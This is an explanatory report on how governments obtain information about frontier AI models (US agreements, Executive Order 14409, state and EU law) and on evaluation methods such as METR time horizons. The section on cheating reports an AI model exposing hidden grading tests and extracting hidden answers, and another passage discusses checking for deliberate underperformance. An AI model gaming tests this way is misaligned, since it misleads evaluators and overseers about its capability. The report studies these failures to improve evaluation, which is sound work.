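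CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP reported that critics feared political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would have trouble detecting interference while the reports stay unpublished, because they have no earlier draft or raw result to compare with what officials announce.

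The British institute has no regulatory powers either, and neither it nor CAISI can make an American developer hand over a model. Transformer still judges the British institute more influential within its own government. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. These lists are limited evidence of CAISI's quality, because CAISI does some testing in classified settings and its findings might never appear in a company's public document. Even so, the difference in money and staff is large enough to explain much of the gap.

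### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a second channel for voluntary testing, led by national security agencies with NIST in a consulting role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It assigns that determination to the NSA's director, after consultation with other officials.

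Developers take part through a voluntary framework. They can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Developers can help choose the partners, which are meant to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days of government access and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

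The benchmark, the decision on whether a model is covered and the access period are all ways of getting information. The choice of trusted partners comes closer to governing conduct, since it affects who receives a model first. Under a further clause, nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials who dislike what they find during the 30 days can warn, advise and ask for more time, but the order gives them no power to block a release.

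The order also sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service says coverage could have gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

The arrangement may not feel voluntary to a developer. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes an order that is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture", and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The same administration had used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models and had delayed one of OpenAI's. A developer deciding whether to cooperate would have to consider those powers even though the order doesn't contain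 them.

### The unpublished framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft and that the White House claimed to have met the deadline. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner wrote the same on 13 October.

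Secrecy makes sense for the cyber benchmark, because developers could train for a published one and its tasks could interest attackers. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and the protection of intellectual property. A bank that wanted to become a trusted partner could read the criteria without seeing any test questions. Cato Institute (2026) lists what the public will not learn, including which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators apply and who the trusted partners are.

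Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies that weren't briefed could also face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left and right wants the framework's text published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Clear rules matter more for open models than for most others, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

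Members of Congress have asked for more openness from both the government and AI companies. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators ask what standards the administration uses to limit access to models, and call for a framework that is "public, durable, and technically grounded". In *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks, a Republican, wants the government to see more of the models that companies have not released.

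### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is voluntary, like the CAISI agreements, but mostly concerns conduct. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatory companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them.

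Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of commitments. Companies monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and prevent the models from accessing computer systems without authorization. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor checks them again, and a committee of the board receives the reports. Only the outside audit produces independent information, and that information goes to the company's own directors. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies need not publish the results.

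Reuters reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether an auditor had enough access to find anything than to check whether a company has announced one by New Year.

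The government may yet ask for more. In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that is considering how officials could verify companies' safety claims themselves. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggests in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to boards while the government keeps the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement. The accord's third layer would then give the government information, but binding a company that refused would probably require legislation.

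### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes disclosure compulsory. It covers developers that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and any involvement by outside evaluators.

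Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The larger developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement goes furthest beyond what a customer can see, but the state receives the company's own summary and has no right to test the model. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

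SB 53 regulates conduct in a few ways. It protects employees who report dangers, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The last rule is stricter than a disclosure requirement, but developers write their own frameworks and can revise them if they publish the changes and their reasons within 30 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

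An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements and dropped most of the rules about what a developer may build or release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that the governor negotiated, it largely follows the Californian statute, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

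### Compulsory audits

A reporting duty relies on the company's own account of itself. From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 also requires a yearly outside audit. This is still a duty to provide information, since a developer can satisfy it by giving the auditor access to its records and paying for the audit, but it is more expensive and intrusive than a report.

Audits need auditors whom people trust. Crowell & Moring reports that California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license organisations to audit models. Transformer notes that a developer would have to engage a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would therefore produce information about models without dictating how companies develop them, but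 a company could leave a serious weakness unfixed after an auditor found it.

Anthropic's draft federal bill fills that gap only for the worst cases. As Baker Botts summarises it, registered evaluators would regularly review each developer and have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The department could then seek a court order only if the model threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

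### Powers to demand access or restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers of any regime now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. These are duties to inform, but the Act also regulates conduct by requiring the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and protect the model against theft.

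Under the Act, the Commission can request documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that breaks these rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

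A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and agree to use outside evaluators in many cases. They report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. They publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way. Unlike the Code, the White House Accord is not backed by a statute.

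### What officials would learn, and when

Suppose a developer with large revenues trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It finishes training on 1 March and uses the model internally, then gives it to trusted partners on 1 June and sells it worldwide from 1 July.

The European Commission could be the first to learn of the model, perhaps months before March, because the developer can tell from its plans that the training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission would learn little at that point about what the model can do. California would receive a summary of the risks of internal use by about the end of May, on the usual three-month schedule, and the public report by 1 July. Under the executive order, American officials could test the model from 2 May if it crossed the classified cyber threshold and the developer agreed. CAISI could start testing earlier, on any date the developer accepted. The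 Accord would not give any of these bodies a right to information or access.

| Regime | Purpose | Trigger | Information obtained | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Information | Developer's consent | Access before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | No duty; mostly halted since June 2026 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Information | Developer's consent | Test access | Some findings appear in developers' own documents | None |
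| Executive Order 14409 | Information, with a say in who gets early access | Classified cyber threshold and developer's consent | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | Benchmark classified, framework withheld | None |
| White House Accord | Conduct | Signature | Auditor's report to the company's board | No duty | None |
| State laws | Mostly information | 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties above $500 million in revenue (California, New York); yearly audit from 2028 (Illinois) | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents; audit findings in Illinois | Frameworks and model reports public in California and New York | Up to $1 million a violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
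| EU AI Act and Code | Both | 10²⁵ FLOP | Early notice, documents, incidents, access on demand | Summaries where needed | Fines up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal |

### Weighing agreements against duties

The main advantage of an agreement is speed. CAISI began testing without a new statute, and its staff could examine unreleased models while legislators were still debating definitions. A developer may also show more to a tester it has invited than to a regulator that might fine it. If the science of testing changes, the two sides can change what they test without new legislation.

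Either side can also withdraw. So far the main problem has been the administration rather than developers. It stopped CAISI's reports and removed one of its directors, without needing a vote for either. A statute would have made at least some of this harder. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the ceiling House appropriators had set. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than the implied British budget. Neither bill alone would make the government act on CAISI's results.

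Agreements also leave out any developer that refuses to sign. If four of five frontier developers sign, the fifth may be the one with the most to hide. A reporting duty covers all five, as well as future companies that officials have had no contact with.

Reporting duties last, but their compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve, and a legislature may take years to revise them. The executive order avoids this problem by using a cyber capability score, which tracks the danger more directly and which officials can update. But a model's score isn't known until it has been tested, so a statute could use compute to trigger an early report and a capability score to decide which models get longer testing.

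New legislation can also remove existing duties. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may still move faster than Congress. For now, the United States would do well to keep the agreements for deep testing and use statutes for what developers shouldn't be free to withhold, such as notice of a large training run and reports of serious incidents. Published test results should include at least the test's purpose, the date, the model version and the conclusion, even when the questions have to stay secret.

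### Who checks the cyber standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The order reduces this problem a little by having the Treasury and CISA share the work of developing the benchmark and requiring the director to consult other officials, though all of them work for the same administration.

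A mistake could easily go unnoticed because the testers' tools and the model's score are both secret. Suppose the threshold is 60% of a set of classified tasks, and a model scores 55% because the testers gave it poor tools. With better ones it would have scored 70%. The model is not designated, so the government never asks for its 30 days. An outside expert who knew the tools and the score might spot the error at once.

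Under the proposed remedy, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres work for government sponsors under contracts that restrict outside work. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital or utility could tell whether it qualified.

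The proposal deals well with technical error and developers' influence. It does less to address government pressure, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already holds contracts with them. Publishing the assessors' general conclusions, or letting a congressional committee read the full ones, would help. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and resources. If the assessor needed ten days of the 30-day access period to repeat the tests, officials would have 20 days left to prepare banks and hospitals before the model reached its first outside users.

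## Testing a model and estimating its capability

The testers' choice of tools raised the score in that example from 55% to 70%. Evaluators also decide how to define the capability, which tasks represent it, how long the model may work and what counts as success. Any of these decisions can change a score by as much as the difference between one model and its successor. METR has described its choices in detail, so its procedure is a useful example of an evaluation from start to finish.

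### Defining the capability and choosing tasks

METR measures the time horizon of AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This measure is more exact than "good at programming," which is too vague to test. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent itself usually needs much less time, because it writes code faster and looks fewer things up.

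METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks from two larger collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of shorter problems. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task must have a clear success criterion that a program can check, and must be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A single long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

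Automatic checking makes scoring easy and consistent, but it skews tests towards tidy problems. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole and not only by automatic tests.

### Timing skilled people

METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow worker distorts less than the ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

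These times probably overstate how long an expert would need in their own job, since the contractors, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, start with no knowledge of the project. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, because the people who gave up would presumably have needed the longest.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much such errors matter. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore safer for comparing models than for claiming that a model can do exactly five hours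 of human work. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well.

### Running the model and scoring its work

To test an agent, an evaluator needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in steps. Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training.

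METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then moves to a separate, larger test set, because tuning a scaffold on the test itself would partly select for luck. Suppose evaluators try 20 scaffolds on the same ten tasks and keep the highest score. Even if every scaffold had a true success rate of 50%, that score would be at least eight out of ten about two-thirds of the time.

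The agent also works under time and token limits, and if these are too low, the score will understate its capability. Suppose 30 of 100 runs end because the agent reaches its token limit, and doubling the limit turns 12 of those into successes. The first score was then at least 12 points too low. The evaluator can keep raising the limit until the score levels off or a run costs more than a plausible attacker would pay, and should publish the limit along with the score.

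METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. The runs could in theory be done in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and some tasks need repair. That would use up a good part of a 30-day access period.

After the runs finish, METR checks the transcripts, which are complete records of what the agent wrote and did. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them. They look for successes the agent didn't earn and failures caused by something other than the agent's ability. AI models can help read the transcripts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. The review also gave METR some evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

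The last step is to state the uncertainty in the estimate. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. An estimate of 240 minutes for another model would fall within that range, so that model might be no better.

### Deriving the time horizon

To turn task results into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

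p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

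ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Each doubling of t reduces the right-hand side by b, so it multiplies the odds of success by e⁻ᵇ.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is the "4 hours and 50 minutes" that AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) takes as its example. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Putting both horizons into the formula gives:

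1.386 = b × (log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) = b × 3.42

So b is about 0.4, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve then predicts these success rates for Opus 4.5:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |

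The two horizons are so far apart because the slope is gentle. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds, which requires halving the task length 3.42 times, so the 50% horizon is about 10.7 (2^3.42) times as long as the 80% horizon. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be 111 minutes.

The slope is gentle partly because the time a task takes people is a rough guide to how difficult it is for an AI system. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. For the same reason, an evaluator usually learns more from new tasks than from repeating old ones.

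The first row of the table helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could dominate the result.

The formula assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is in the flat range, where a small change in a model's scores can shift the estimate by many minutes, while the 289-minute figure is outside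 that range and more reliable.

### METR's latest measurements

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, then among the best models. By May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The newest values come from an update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, which uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours). Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so this figure is less precise than the 289 minutes for Opus 4.5.

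METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), none of the designs was useful to METR, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to support a separate time horizon.

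### What ten attempts can show

A single long test raises a different statistical problem, because each attempt is expensive and evaluators make few of them. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. One result was three complete attacks in 10 attempts, and another was six in 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference.

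A 95% confidence interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. One common method, the Wilson interval, includes a rate p if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. For three successes in 10, the condition is:

|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 10)

If p is 0.6, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.304, so a true rate of 60% only just fits. The lowest rate that fits is about 11%. The same calculation for six successes gives an interval from about 31% to 83%, so any true rate between about 31% and 60% fits both results.

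Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so it helps to compare the results directly. If the true rate was the same in both groups and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the groups would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. With 40 attempts in each group and the same proportions (12 successes against 24), chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time.

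Zero successes in 10 attempts rules out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. A model with a true success rate of p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. In the hospital example, ten failures would therefore not quite show that the model was below the 25% warning level. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 attempts without a success. Even a 5% rate could matter, because an attacker who can try 20 hospitals would have a 64% chance of getting into at least one.

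Evaluators can learn more from the same ten attempts by recording how far each one got. Suppose for simplicity that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failed step ends the attack. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish only 3.4% of its attacks (0.9³²), so it would probably fail all ten attempts, even though it would complete almost nine steps on average. It would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attacks, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. On a long test, a small gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump in capability, which evaluators could anticipate from the record of steps.

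These intervals account only for random variation between attempts. If real networks are better defended than the simulated one, or if the scaffold is poor, running more attempts will narrow the interval but won't correct the resulting error.

### A scaffold that lowers the score

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest measurement of how much a scaffold matters. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the rules and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories into summaries. The table gives the score and the total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars,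 at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the second harness with reasoning effort set to none than on the first at maximum effort. The better results also cost less, so they cannot have come from extra spending.

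OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified the cause some weeks earlier, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten complete video games elsewhere. Staff read the attempts and saw that the model spent a long time on each move without making progress. The harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

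OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a large effect too, and the explanation fits the transcripts. The signs that a scaffold is the problem are that the agent repeats work it has already done and that the score is far out of line with the model's other results. The remedy is to try at least two scaffolds, including the one the developer uses in its own products, and to publish each result with the conditions of the test.

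Monitors need both of ARC Prize's figures for Astra. If capability means what competent people can get a system to do, 99.9% is the better estimate, and an official deciding whether a warning is due should use it. To compare models, the official should keep the harness the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness used for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain.

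ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which Astra could run its own code. Astra wrote small programs for each game, including one that solved mazes and one that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no such help. A monitor worried about attackers would want to measure that combined performance, because attackers could also let a model run code.

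### Cheating

Agents sometimes get the reward for a task without doing it. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to improve a result. It found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

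Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The differences are so large because a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of more than eight hours, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate on these tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

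None of the three rules measures exactly what a monitor wants. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so METR's usual rule tends to underestimate capability. Counting the runs as successes measures a different skill, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. That skill has no bearing on whether a model can do research, but it is highly relevant to cyberattacks, so a monitor should record it separately rather than delete it.

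METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

Evaluators can see cheating in transcripts, for example when an agent searches for the grading program or submits an answer without doing the work. METR suspects that prompts and the wording of instructions also influence how often models cheat. Evaluators can therefore close the loophole, state plainly which methods are off limits, and run the task again. Until then, they should publish the result under each scoring rule, because a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not know how much it depended on the scoring rule.

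### Faulty and leaked tasks

A correct solution to a test task can still be marked as a failure. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check each solution. An OpenAI audit from February 2026 examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

A programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly could still fail the tests for those 82 and score only 84%. A model could score much higher only by happening to match the tests' unstated requirements or by having seen the solutions before. OpenAI found that the second was possible, since leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Bad tests lower a capable model's score and leaked problems raise a weaker model's score, so the total may look reasonable even when both faults have distorted it.

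A task may be faulty if every strong model fails it, or if models fail it with answers that experts consider correct. Timing people on the tasks can catch such faults early, because a task that several skilled people cannot complete needs checking before any model attempts it. Evaluators can then repair or remove the task and rescore all the earlier models, since rescoring only the newest would create a false appearance of improvement. Replacement benchmarks need these checks too. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind.

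Leaked test problems can affect a model's answers in different ways. The model may reproduce a published solution word for word, including details that were not in the problem, or do much better on public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 public problems and 60 of 100 new problems that experts consider equally hard. The 60% is the better estimate of its ability, and the other 20 points probably reflect familiarity with the public problems.

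The main remedy is again to keep the questions secret. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models using sequestered data, which model developers can't access. The questions can still leak through the company that runs the model. METR uses outside providers for models whose weights are public, and requires them to keep no record of its private tasks.

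Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to catch errors, as with the classified cyber benchmark. As a sensible compromise, NIST could publish a sample of old questions and let independent reviewers check the rest in confidence.

### Tasks too easy for the newest models

Every benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, which evaluators call saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score with another logistic curve:

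score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope is proportional to the score times one minus the score, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 at 98%. A small gain in capability therefore moves the score about 13 times as far at 50% as at 98%. Scores near the bottom are as uninformative as scores near the top. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though one is much more capable than the other.

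OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling of three benchmarks, scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A better model could hardly score higher, so these results give only a lower bound on Astra's capability.

Saturation affects time horizons in a similar way. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. Without failures on long tasks, little limits how far out the fitted curve puts the 50% point, so small changes in the data can move it by days. A sign of this is an interval that extends much further above the estimate than below it, such as the 5 to 40 hours around Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours.

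Evaluators need to add harder tasks before the old ones become too easy, but timing people on them is expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks of 40 hours each, with three people attempting each one at $100 an hour. Their pay alone would come to $600,000, and some of them would fail the tasks. This helps explain why METR's new suite relies mostly on estimated times. An evaluator on a budget could time people on a random sample of the long tasks and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

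### Comparing test results with real work

A test can have none of these faults and still give a poor idea of what a model does at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides figures for a rough comparison. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

METR's formula can turn these into a horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The odds of success fall from 0.85 to 0.54 between them, which makes b about 0.46, close to the value for Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon is then about 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. This estimate is rough, because such a curve fits any two points perfectly, but it is far below the working week that METR's new suite gives for the best models.

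In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts OpenAI's data upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and gets the same 16 minutes. He finds about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and concludes that such charts are badly misleading about real capability.

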